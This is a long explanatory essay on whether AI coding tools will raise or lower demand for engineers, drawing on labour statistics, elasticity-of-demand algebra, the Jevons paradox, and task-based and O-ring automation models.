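# Will AI-driven productivity gains reduce or increase demand for engineers?

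## What does the question ask, and how is demand for engineers measured?

AI tools that write computer code let engineers produce more in an hour. An employer can then make the same amount of software with fewer engineers, or take on projects that used to cost too much and keep as many engineers as before, or more. Which of these happens across the economy depends on how much more engineering people want once it becomes cheaper. It makes sense to look at software first, because AI use is furthest along there. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve, cites figures showing that computing and mathematical jobs made up 3.4% of the US workforce in early 2025 but accounted for more than a third of queries to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

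In January 2026, leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said that AI wrote all of their code (Fortune, 2026). In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). Yet the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 (Bessen, *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, 2026).

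Figures for the share of code written by AI are weaker evidence than they look. Google's 75% covers only its own new code, which its engineers still have to approve, and nobody has measured the share for the industry, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out. In a survey by the company Sonar, 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Some figures are targets. Meta wanted 65% of the engineers on certain teams to write more than three quarters of their code with AI in the first half of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

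Even an accurate estimate of the share of code written by AI would not measure the labour saved. When an engineer describes a function to an AI tool, then reads, corrects and tests the result, the code counts as AI-written whether the work takes half the usual time or just as long.

### The tools

There are two main kinds of AI coding tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot popularized before ChatGPT was released, suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects them. A coding agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, reads the existing code, makes changes across many files, runs the program and keeps revising until the tests pass. The best-known agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In April 2026, Pichai described Google's engineers as supervisors of autonomous digital teams and said that one complex code migration had gone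 six times faster than was possible a year earlier. By late 2026, the strongest agents often complete jobs that would take a skilled developer a day or more.

The difference between autocomplete and agents matters for employment because autocomplete speeds up the person writing code, while an agent can take over a whole coding task and leave the person to specify the work and check it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) tracked the adoption of both tools at 718 firms. Both raised coding productivity, but neither produced a matching change in the firms' software output or employment.

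### Who counts as an engineer

Official statistics have no single category for the people technology companies call engineers, but the closest is software developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, an entry in the US government's handbook of occupations, describes developers as the people who work out what users need, design the software, plan how its parts fit together and maintain it. Some write the code, and some direct others who do. Developers held about 1.72 million jobs in 2025.

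Computer programmers are a separate and much smaller occupation. They turn developers' designs into instructions that a computer can follow, and held 121,200 jobs in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*. *Computer Programmers* in O*NET OnLine, the Labor Department's database of job content, likewise describes them as working from specifications that developers or others have written.

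The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of developers will grow 10% between 2025 and 2035. It projects a 6% decline for programmers between 2024 and 2034, because companies are automating repetitive coding and developers will take over some of the more skilled programming. Headlines about falling programmer employment and record developer employment can therefore both be accurate. Developers outnumber programmers by about fourteen to one, so the decline in programmers barely affects any total that includes both.

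The boundary between programmers and developers is also blurry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that their duties overlap in some businesses, and a firm that retitles its programmers as developers can move them from a shrinking occupation to a growing one without changing their work. Crane and Soto ran into a version of this problem because the official list of developers' tasks suggests that developers hardly code. They thought this was wrong, checked it against workers' own descriptions of their jobs, and overrode it.

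To solve this, they defined a broader group called coders. It includes the occupations for which programming is most important, with a cut-off of 2.76 on a five-point scale, and covers about 3.7% of US workers. Developers, programmers, web developers, database administrators and physicists are all in the group. Mechanical engineers (2.54) and computer hardware engineers (2.50) fall just below the cut-off.

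That cut-off leaves out many kinds of engineers outside software. Computer hardware engineers design processors, circuit boards and other equipment, electrical engineers design circuits and power systems, and mechanical engineers design machines. Computer hardware engineers held only 76,800 jobs in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Hardware Engineers*. Prospects also vary between engineering fields. The Bureau's *Force, mass, mechanisms, and vectors* (2026) projects that civil engineering will grow by 5% in the decade to 2034 and nuclear engineering will shrink by about 1%. An average across all engineers would therefore be a poor guide to any one field, and a finding about software developers may not apply to people who design bridges or chips.

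Even within one occupation, the count depends on the survey. Bessen's count of 2.5 million developers and the official count of 1.72 million were taken a few months apart, which is too short a time to explain the gap. The official figure comes mainly from employer reports. Crane and Soto use the Current Population Survey, in which household members describe their own jobs. In that survey, developers made up 1.37% of US employment in 2022, or roughly 2.2 million people. Bessen's number is much closer to that series, so it probably comes from the household survey too. Either source can be used to follow a trend, but subtracting a figure in one from a figure in the other gives a meaningless result.

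### Five measures of demand

Researchers and journalists infer demand for engineers from five indicators. Much of the public argument comes from people confusing one indicator with another.

The number of engineers employed is the most basic measure. It shows whether the economy uses more engineers than before, which is the plainest reading of the question. But it moves slowly, because it changes only by the difference between hires and separations (everyone who quits or is dismissed). If a firm with 1,000 engineers loses 100 in a year and hires 150, it ends the year with 1,050. If it hires only 110, it still grows to 1,010, but a graduate looking for a job there faces over a quarter fewer openings.

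Hires are therefore a more sensitive measure of changes in employers' plans. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite research finding that AI affects jobs by slowing hiring, not by increasing separations. Their sensible explanation is that firms that dismiss experienced staff pay severance and lose the unwritten knowledge that makes AI tools useful. But hiring can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as when fewer people quit and fewer posts need refilling.

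Job postings appear earlier still, often within days of a decision to recruit, but they record only an intention to hire. A company can advertise a job it never fills, fill one it never advertised, or recruit ten people with a single advertisement. Openings also don't imply that an occupation is growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers over the coming decade, but expects the occupation to grow by only about 18,500 a year. Most of the other openings are to replace people who retire or change occupation. The Bureau also expects about 5,500 openings a year for programmers, even though it projects that their number will fall.

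Separations attract the most attention because layoffs make news, but they are poor evidence about AI unless something else establishes the cause. When Snap, the maker of Snapchat, dismissed about 1,000 people in April 2026, its chief executive mainly cited AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an activist investor had been campaigning for cost cuts, and that the cuts included 150 posts in the augmented-reality division, a pattern that AI would not obviously produce. Official forms may instead understate AI's role. New York State asks companies that give notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI played a part, and by late May 2026 only one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Employers fill in the form themselves, and some may prefer not to tick the box, so the low number is at best weak evidence that AI played a part in few layoffs.

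Wages can reflect unmet demand that headcounts miss, because pay rises before employment does when employers cannot find the engineers they want. But pay also depends on supply, and the median shifts with the mix of people employed. If a firm stops hiring juniors, its median salary will rise even though it wants fewer engineers. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics median for developers and testers rose by 2.0%, from $131,450 to $134,040, while the median for all US workers rose by 3.0%. This slower growth is consistent with a weaker market for developers and testers, but a single year's change in a survey estimate is too little evidence for a conclusion.

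On any of these measures, demand can grow more slowly without falling. Crane and Soto estimate that coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards. At the old rate, 100 coders would have become 115 in three years; at the new rate, they became 103. There are therefore more coders than before, but there may well be fewer than there would have been without AI. Checking this requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Extending the old trend is the crudest way to make one, since interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom and the fortunes of particular industries could also have slowed growth.

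### The growth identity

Underneath every forecast in this debate lies a piece of arithmetic. Labour productivity is output divided by the number of workers (or by the hours they work). Turned round, that means

employment = output ÷ labour productivity

and for small changes the growth rates follow by subtraction:

employment growth ≈ output growth − labour productivity growth.

Suppose software output grows by 9% in a year and output per developer grows by 6%. Employment then grows by about 3% (1.09 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 1.028). If productivity growth doubled to 12% and output still grew by 9%, employment would fall by nearly 3%. If output growth also rose, to 15%, employment would grow by nearly 3%.

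The first set of numbers is close to Bessen's figures. Bessen divides US software output, adjusted for price changes, by the number of developers and finds that productivity grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Output grew by about 9.3% a year. These figures work better as an illustration than as a measurement, because Bessen does not say which years the 9.3% covers, and three years of 3% growth in employment would have added only about 200,000 developers, half the increase that Bessen reports.

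The relation is true by definition, so it cannot settle who is right, but it shows what each argument assumes about output. Someone who says "AI makes developers 50% more productive, so a third of them will go" is assuming that output stays fixed, while someone who says "Developers have always become more productive and there have always been more of them" is assuming that output will keep growing faster than productivity. Output also depends on productivity, because higher productivity lowers the cost of software and people buy more software when it is cheaper. Whether employment rises or falls depends on how strongly buyers respond to the lower price, which economists call the elasticity of demand.

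"Output" here means finished software that somebody uses or pays for, not lines of code. If agents double the amount of code but half of it is still waiting for human review, neither output nor productivity, as used in the identity, has doubled.

### Three positions

Bessen argues that demand will grow because AI makes software cheaper and better, which leads people to want so much more of it that output grows faster than productivity and the number of developers rises. Bessen thinks this can continue for the near future because people are still needed to design new products and to verify that the software does what the design requires. Those who expect demand to shrink argue that AI will take over so much of the work, so quickly, that no likely growth in output can make up for it. The most prominent of them is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose warning of "an oncoming white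 collar bloodbath", quoted by Chen and Stratton, covers office work well beyond engineering. Others expect demand to shift away from beginners and routine coding and towards people with the experience to specify and judge the work. The best-known evidence for this shift comes from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Crane and Soto summarise it as a decline in the employment of young workers relative to older ones within the occupations most exposed to AI.

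## When does higher productivity lead to more employment?

The growth identity doesn't determine how much more software people buy once engineers become more productive, so we need to add a demand curve. Bessen (2019) did this in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* to explain why employment in American textiles, steel and car making rose and then fell, and the same steps work for software.

Let A be labour productivity, here the number of programs an engineer finishes in a year, and let w be the engineer's annual wage. Assume for now that engineers are the only cost of making software and that competition stops firms from charging more than cost. The price of a program is then

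P = w ÷ A.

An engineer who earns $150,000 and finishes three programs a year makes them for $50,000 each. The quantity that buyers want depends on the price:

Q = k × P^(−e)

Here k stands for the size of the market and e is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. The number of engineers, L, is total output divided by output per engineer:

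L = Q ÷ A = k × w^(−e) × A^(e−1).

If productivity rises by a factor of A while wages and the size of the market stay the same, the price falls and sales are multiplied by A^e, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Each program also needs only 1/A as many engineers, so employment is multiplied by A^(e−1). Employment rises if e is above 1, because the extra sales outweigh the saving in labour, and falls if e is below 1.

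Suppose AI raises productivity by 50%, so that the price falls by a third. The result for different elasticities is as follows.

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Software output | Engineers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (output stays fixed) | no change | −33% |
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% |
| 1 | +50% | no change |
| 2 | +125% | +50% |

If wages are the only cost, everything customers spend on software goes to engineers. At a fixed wage, the number of engineers then rises only if customers spend more on software in total after the price cut than before.

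A bigger productivity gain makes the change in employment larger but doesn't alter its direction. Newport's *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox* describes the common fear that if one programmer can do the work of five, companies will fire 80% of their programmers. That follows only if output stays fixed. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, employment would fall by 55%, and with an elasticity of 2 it would rise to five times its original level. Bessen uses the same reasoning against the view that AI will destroy jobs because it is improving quickly. When demand is elastic enough and people still do part of the work, faster progress means faster job growth.

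### Why the elasticity changes as prices fall

Elasticity is unlikely to stay constant over a large fall in price, although assuming that it does simplifies the algebra. Bessen's explanation starts from an observation that the French engineer Jules Dupuit published in 1844. When stone gets cheaper, existing users benefit, and other people start using it in place of brick or to pave roads. A demand curve in effect ranks possible uses by how much each is worth to the buyer, and each price cut makes the next few uses worthwhile.

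Suppose there are 100 possible software projects that each need the same amount of work, and their value to customers is spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. At first, a project takes one engineer a year and costs $80,000. Customers order the 20 projects worth more than that, so firms need 20 engineers. When productivity doubles, the cost falls to $40,000, customers order 60 projects, and firms need 30 engineers. After a second doubling, the cost is $20,000, customers order 80 projects, and firms need 20 engineers. After a third, customers order 90 projects and firms need only about 11 engineers.

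The technology improved at the same rate throughout, and the value customers placed on software did not change. Employment rose and then fell because most of the valuable projects were too expensive at the start and few were left to do by the end. In this example, demand stops being elastic once the price drops below $50,000. Bessen proves that a similar turning point exists for several other common distributions of value, and argues that the American textile industry passed its turning point when people had most of the cloth they wanted.

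This weakens the argument from past growth, because the next fall in software prices starts lower on the list of uses than earlier falls did. But AI may also make possible new kinds of software that nobody could have ordered at any price, which would add uses at the top of the list.

### When engineers are only part of the cost

Software companies also pay for computing, sales staff, managers and offices. Call the engineers' share of total cost s. When engineers become 1% more productive, total cost falls by only s%, and sales rise by e × s%. Each unit of output still takes 1% less engineering. Employment therefore grows only if e × s is greater than 1, or

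e > 1 ÷ s.

If engineers account for half of the cost, the threshold is 2. If they account for a quarter, it is 4.

For large gains the threshold is higher still. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, with $50 going to engineers and $50 to other inputs that the firm needs in fixed proportion to its output. If engineers' productivity doubles, the engineering cost falls to $25 and the total to $75. The price falls by 25%, but each unit now takes half as much engineering, so sales have to double to keep the same number of engineers employed. A 25% price cut doubles sales only if the elasticity e is about 2.4. This is above 2 because the engineers' share of the cost shrinks from a half to a third as productivity rises, so the later part of the gain reduces the price less. With an elasticity of 2, employment falls by 11% in this example, whereas it would double if engineers were the only cost.

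The assumption of fixed proportions is harsh. When engineering gets cheaper, a firm can use more of it and less of something else, for example by having engineers rewrite a program so that it needs less rented computing. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give a formula for how strongly demand for labour responds to its price:

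(1 − s) × σ + s × e.

When engineers become more productive, engineering costs employers less, so employment rises if the elasticity of demand for engineering with respect to its cost exceeds 1. If engineers account for half of a product's cost and other inputs can't replace them, this requires the price elasticity of demand for the product to exceed 2. With the same cost share but an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between engineers and other inputs, product demand elasticity has to exceed only 1.5. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, the threshold is 1 whatever the engineers' share of cost. The idea that demand for a type of worker is less responsive to wages when those workers are a small share of cost goes back to the economist Alfred Marshall. Peirson (1988), in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, explains John Hicks's correction, which is that the rule holds only when demand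 for the product is more elastic than substitution between the inputs.

The analysis so far treats AI as something that makes engineers faster, but a coding agent may be closer to a separate input that competes with engineers and keeps getting cheaper. In that case, according to the same lecture notes, cheaper AI raises employment of engineers only if e is greater than σ, where σ now measures how easily AI can replace them. Suppose AI makes up 20% of the cost of software, its price falls by 10%, and the elasticity of demand (e) is 2. Employment then rises by about 3% if AI is hard to substitute for engineers (σ = 0.5) and falls by about 2% if it is easy to substitute (σ = 3).

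The elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour, σ, may also change over time. *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (2025) models a world in which more computing power makes AI both more capable and cheaper, which raises σ. If that is right, demand that protects engineers' jobs today could fail to protect them a few years later, even if customers respond to prices just as strongly.

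### Prices, pay and time

Customers respond to price, which may fall by less than cost. A firm that faces little competition can keep part of the saving as profit. Suppose engineers are again the whole cost, their productivity doubles, and the firm passes on half of the saving. The price falls by 25%, and the elasticity needed to maintain employment is again about 2.4. If engineers are also only half of the cost, the price falls by 12.5% and the required elasticity rises to about 5.2.

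That last figure probably overstates the problem. A bank or hospital that writes software for its own use keeps the whole saving, so for its projects the relevant price falls with cost. Bessen notes that new technology can also raise demand without changing the listed price, by improving a product's quality, fitting it more closely to each customer or speeding up delivery. But some of the gain may be lost before it can affect the price. At the firms that Chen and Stratton tracked, a bottleneck in code review held back the gains from coding agents, so A in the model rises by less than the speed of coding.

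The formula held wages fixed, but pay changes with the demand for engineers. If firms want many more engineers and few are available, pay rises and offsets some of the fall in price. With a 50% productivity gain and an elasticity of 2, employment would rise by 50% at a constant wage. If it takes a 1% rise in pay to attract 1% more engineers, pay and employment each rise by about 14% instead. With an elasticity of 0.5, pay and employment each fall by about 13%, and employment falls by less than the 18% in the table because engineers have become cheaper to hire. Changes in pay therefore make the effect on employment smaller but don't reverse it.

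The elasticity of demand is likely to be lower over one year than over ten. A company can stop hiring within weeks of finding that its staff get more done, but new products take longer because someone has to think of them, fund them, build them and sell them. If the elasticity were 0.5 at first and eventually reached 2, a 50% productivity gain would first cut employment by 18% and later leave it 50% above where it began.

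An early drop in hiring is therefore compatible with either long-run expansion or long-run decline, and anyone who predicts expansion can always say that the new products are still on the way. Bessen argues for patience because past predictions of technological unemployment reliably missed major new uses of technology. But Bessen's analysis, published in 2019, covers only the following ten or twenty years, because after that markets may be saturated and AI may be able to replace whole occupations.

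### What Jevons argued about coal

Most people who argue today that higher productivity will increase employment cite the Jevons paradox, named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's coal consumption. Many people expected efficiency to protect the coal supply, because existing designs wasted most of the energy in their fuel and better ones could do more work with the same amount of coal or less.

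Jevons illustrates the argument with a blast furnace, which uses coal to make iron. Total coal use equals the number of furnaces multiplied by the coal each one burns. If a new design burns less coal for the same yield of iron, profits rise and investors build more furnaces. The price of iron falls, people buy more of it, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the new design saves. Jevons's history of the steam engine follows the same pattern. The earliest engine, Thomas Savery's, wasted so much fuel that hardly anyone could afford to run it, so total coal use by these engines was almost zero. In 1769 an average engine could raise about 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel of coal. By 1859 the average for engines in Cornwall was 54 million, and steam power had spread to mines, factories and towns that could never have afforded the older machines.

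Jevons excluded coal burned in household grates, up to a third of the total, from this argument because a family that learned to heat its home with less coal would mostly save the difference. He also conceded that greater efficiency might not raise coal use within a single industry, and relied in those cases on growth in other industries that the first one stimulated. In modern terms, he believed that demand for coal was elastic in industry but not in households. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) recounts that John Maynard Keynes later judged even the industrial argument "over-strained and exaggerated". It is also hard to tell how much of a rise in coal use came from better engines, because Britain's population, railways and trade were all growing at the time.

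The algebra is the same for software, with engineering hours in place of coal and finished programs in place of iron. AI lets firms make a program with fewer hours of engineering, just as a better furnace made a ton of iron with less coal. Total hours rise if demand for programs is elastic enough. Jevons used labour as one of the supporting examples for the claim about coal, writing that new machinery throws people out of work "for the moment" but that demand for the cheaper products eventually creates more jobs than before. According to Jevons, seamstresses had often earned more since the sewing machine arrived.

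*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) gives two conditions for the Jevons paradox to hold for labour: demand must be sensitive to price, and human skills must remain a necessary complement to the tasks that AI takes over. The comparison with coal is weak on the second condition, because more efficient furnaces still needed coal, while software needs engineers only as long as AI cannot specify, check and repair it without them. If AI could do the whole job, even a large rise in demand for software would not increase employment for engineers.

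### From more software to more engineers

The usual argument about software engineers is that AI makes software cheaper, so people will want more of it, and companies will therefore need more engineers. The programmer and writer Simon Willison raised this in July 2024 as "one possibility" rather than predicting it (Willison, 2024). Later versions are more confident and cover more professions. Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, applies the paradox to lawyers and accountants too.

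Cheaper software nearly always leads to more software, but producing more software does not always require more engineers. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 50% productivity gain leads to 22% more software and 18% fewer engineers. Several kinds of data seem to show that the amount of software is growing, but this is weak evidence of job growth unless the amount grows faster than productivity. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) uses the paradox as a way of thinking about software production, and treats the size of the expansion as an empirical question that cannot be answered from productivity gains alone.

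People also switch from one resource to another mid-argument without noticing. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that the Jevons paradox had struck again and that use of AI would "skyrocket". That claim is about the use of AI, which can multiply whether the number of engineers rises, falls or stays the same. Schmidt (2026), who coaches chief technology officers, complains in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong* that people then carelessly extend the argument from AI to developers' jobs. Schmidt also cites a 2025 paper by Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, who object that both optimists and critics of AI use the paradox as a rhetorical weapon.

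Engineers may also not be the ones who write the extra software. In *Jevons Inversion*, David Jayatillake objects that people usually apply the paradox on the assumption that the same people do the work. Schmidt goes further and predicts more software with fewer developers, for three reasons. Many companies are short of good ideas, and hiring more developers won't supply them. AI is raising developers' output faster than demand for developers is growing; Schmidt knows a freelancer who now handles six projects at once. And restaurant owners, teachers and other people who never employed a developer can build their own tools with AI.

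The first two reasons both assume that demand is inelastic, and Schmidt has little evidence for that. A freelancer with six projects is evidence that productivity has risen, but also that one person found six paying customers. The third reason is stronger because it does not depend on elasticity. Suppose software output doubles while engineers become 50% more productive. The number of engineers rises by a third if they write all of the software, but falls by 11% if people outside the profession write a third of it.

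Schmidt's own projects suggest that software people build for themselves may or may not reduce demand for engineers. They include a newsletter tool and a program for managing coaching clients, each with a single user. Software like this takes no work from engineers if its owner would otherwise have gone without it. But Schmidt built some of these tools instead of paying for a subscription, and that money used to help pay the developers of another product.

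A similar distinction applies to the hours within a single job. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026) point out in *The Directions of Technical Change* that software engineers can vary how they divide their time between writing code, debugging, documentation and review, and that supervising an AI tool takes some of the same time and attention. An engineer who can write code twice as fast but needs to test all of it may well spend less of the week writing code and more of it testing. So the number of engineering jobs could grow sharply without a similar increase in the hours spent programming.

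### The lump-of-labour error

People who expect higher productivity to increase employment often accuse their opponents of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do, so that whatever a machine does leaves less for people. According to *As Common as Ditchwater*, the "theory of the Lump of Labour" comes from an 1891 article by the British writer David Schloss. In 2026 David George of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, made the same accusation against those who predict mass unemployment from AI. Fortune (2026) summarised his essay, in which he argues that when one activity becomes cheaper, people find new things to want, and this creates new kinds of work.

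It is right to criticize forecasts that hold output fixed. They set the price elasticity of demand at zero, and there is no good reason to think that buyers ignore the price of software. But employment grows only if the elasticity is above 1 in the simplest case, or above a threshold of 2 or more when engineers are only half of the cost. If the elasticity is between zero and that threshold, output grows but engineers still lose jobs.

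The new work may also be in another occupation. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* gives the standard reasoning: technology makes goods cheaper, and consumers spend what they save elsewhere, which creates jobs over time. If a retailer saves $2 million on software and its customers spend the money on restaurant meals and physiotherapy, total employment may not change, but there are fewer engineers and more cooks and physiotherapists. A 50-year-old developer who loses a job gains little from a vacancy for a physiotherapist. *Hoxie on “Fixed Group Demand Theory” (the “lump of labor”)* (2017) reprints a 1917 passage in which the American economist Robert Hoxie made this kind of objection. Hoxie accepted the economists' argument for society as a whole and in the long run, but said that as far as workers were concerned there was "no society as a whole".

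Someone can also predict a fall in engineering jobs without assuming that the amount of work is fixed. They may accept that people will always want more software but expect AI to write the additional software too. Unlimited human wants do not rule out this prediction, which depends on how much of an engineer's work AI can take over.

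## What happens when AI automates only part of an engineer's work?

An engineer's job is made up of tasks such as finding out what users need and designing, writing, testing and repairing programs. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) analyses all production as a set of tasks that firms assign either to people or to machines and software. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which has two opposite effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect lowers demand because people no longer do those tasks. The productivity effect raises it because production gets cheaper, so firms sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks. Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, and in this framework these always increase the demand for labour.

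Acemoglu and Restrepo measure demand by the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers:

wage bill = value added × labour's share of value added

Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Suppose a software company has value added of $10 million and pays half of it, $5 million, to engineers. AI then takes over enough tasks to cut the engineers' share to 40%. If value added grows to $12.5 million, the company still spends $5 million on engineers and can employ as many as before at the same pay. If value added grows only to $11 million, it spends $4.4 million and employs 12% fewer.

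In this framework, automation that saves little money threatens jobs more than automation that saves a lot. Suppose a program costs $100,000 to make, all of it engineers' pay, and AI takes over $20,000 of that work. Each program now needs a fifth less engineering, so firms must sell 25% more programs to keep all their engineers. If the AI costs $18,000 per program, the price falls by only 2%, and sales grow enough only if the elasticity of demand is about 11. If the AI costs $1,000, the price falls by 19%, and an elasticity of about 1.06 is enough. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation that saves little "so-so technologies". Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human staff without working very well. A coding agent that needs so much checking that it barely saves money would be another example.

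### New tasks

Much of software engineering began as new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that computers replaced some office work but also created app development, database design and computer security. They attribute about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 to occupations in which job titles or tasks changed.

New tasks don't always keep pace with automation, though. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987, displacement by automation reduced US labour demand by 0.48% a year while new tasks added 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks added only 0.35%. They infer both effects indirectly, from changes in labour's share of income that wages and the cost of capital can't explain, so the estimates may also reflect other causes.

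For engineers, the most obvious new task is supervising AI. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, describes research by Annie Vella on how 158 professional software engineers used AI. They reported spending less of their effort creating software and more verifying it. Vella uses the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing the AI, judging its output and correcting its mistakes. This work barely existed a few years ago, but the finding doesn't show that it takes as many hours as the coding it replaced.

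New kinds of work also tend to pay a premium because few people have the necessary expertise, according to research by the economist David Autor and colleagues, summarised in MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* If supervising AI requires rare skills, it could raise engineers' pay even if it doesn't create many jobs.

### How a bottleneck limits the gain

The size of the productivity effect depends on whether plentiful AI output can make up for scarce human effort. Economists often describe this with a formula:

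Y = (a × X^r + (1 − a) × H^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is finished software, X is AI-assisted output such as code, and H is human effort on everything else, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the result. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much X matters relative to H. The elasticity of substitution between X and H is 1 ÷ (1 − r).

Let a = 0.5 and r = −3. The elasticity is then 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25, the value that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated for software development. If X and H both start at 1, Y is also 1. When AI doubles X, output becomes

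Y = (0.5 × 2^(−3) + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21.

As the amount of code, X, grows, X^(−3) shrinks towards zero and output, Y, approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%, because human effort becomes the bottleneck.

The result is sensitive to the elasticity. With a = 0.5 and human effort fixed, output grows as follows.

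| Elasticity of substitution | Code doubles | Ten times the code | Unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +21% | +26% | +26% |
| 0.5 | +33% | +82% | +100% |
| 1 | +41% | +216% | no limit |
| 2 | +46% | +333% | no limit |

Small AI gains have similar effects in every row, so early experience with a tool is a poor guide to the limit. The limit also depends on the weight on code. With an elasticity of 0.25, raising that weight to 0.75 raises the limit from 26% to 59%.

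The 26% ceiling assumes that H stays fixed, so it protects jobs less than it appears to. Engineers who no longer write code can spend that time on specification and review. If they used to spend half their time on code and AI now supplies all the code they can use, H doubles and output rises to about 2.5 times its old level. A company whose customers wanted no extra software could then manage with 40% of its engineers.

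The bottleneck does guarantee that extra software needs extra people. Once code is plentiful, output rises in proportion to H, so 10% more software takes 10% more human effort. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) uses a related formula to show that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work on the other steps, while automating all of them lowers it.

### O-ring jobs

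In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer described an extreme kind of bottleneck in his O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product's value depends on the quality of all its steps multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin the product. If a project has ten steps and each has a 99% chance of going right, the project succeeds about 90% of the time. If each step has a 95% chance, the project succeeds only about 60% of the time.

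Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker with several tasks and a fixed number of hours. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the algebra. The worker divides the time equally among n tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. When AI takes over k of the tasks, the worker has more time for each of the others, and output is multiplied by

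q^k × (n ÷ (n − k))^(n − k),

where q is the quality of the AI's work relative to the worker's earlier work on the same tasks. Suppose an engineer has five tasks and AI takes over one of them, doing it equally well (q = 1). The engineer spends 25% longer on each of the other four, and output rises by a factor of 1.25^4, or about 2.4. Output would rise even if the AI did its task only half as well as the engineer used to, since the break-even value of q is 0.41.

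Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size depends on the assumption that quality keeps rising in proportion to the time spent. An engineer who reviews code for 25% longer won't find 25% more faults if the first reading caught most of them.

Gans and Goldfarb use the model to criticise AI exposure scores, which usually add up the tasks that AI can do. If AI can do four of an engineer's five tasks, a simple score is 80%, but the company still needs someone for the fifth, and that person's work may have become more valuable. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses Dario Amodei's May 2026 remark that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. The remark was more hopeful than Amodei's earlier warnings, but everyone stays employed only if the last 10% fills the whole working day. If people work at the same pace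 as before, customers must want ten times as much output.

The number of tasks left also affects a company's incentive to automate. In Imas's example, a company that spends $10 million to automate one of a worker's 20 tasks still needs the worker, but if it spends the same amount to automate the only task left, it saves the whole salary. This makes long-haul truck driving, which has few core tasks, more vulnerable than jobs with many different tasks, which engineering seems to have. But a commenter on the essay concluded that workers could become more and more valuable as AI takes over their other tasks, and then suddenly lose their jobs when it can do the last one.

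### Easy tasks and expert tasks

The effect on engineers also depends on which tasks AI removes. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two office jobs in which computers took over much of the routine work. Accounting clerks mostly lost easy tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks mostly lost their harder tasks, such as computing prices and compiling inventories, and kept the counting and stocking.

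| US occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson argue that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that remain. When software removes the easy tasks, the average difficulty rises, fewer people qualify, and those who do can earn more. Removing the expert tasks lets more people do the job, and pay falls. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers. Satellite navigation replaced their knowledge of the streets, which led to many more drivers on lower pay.

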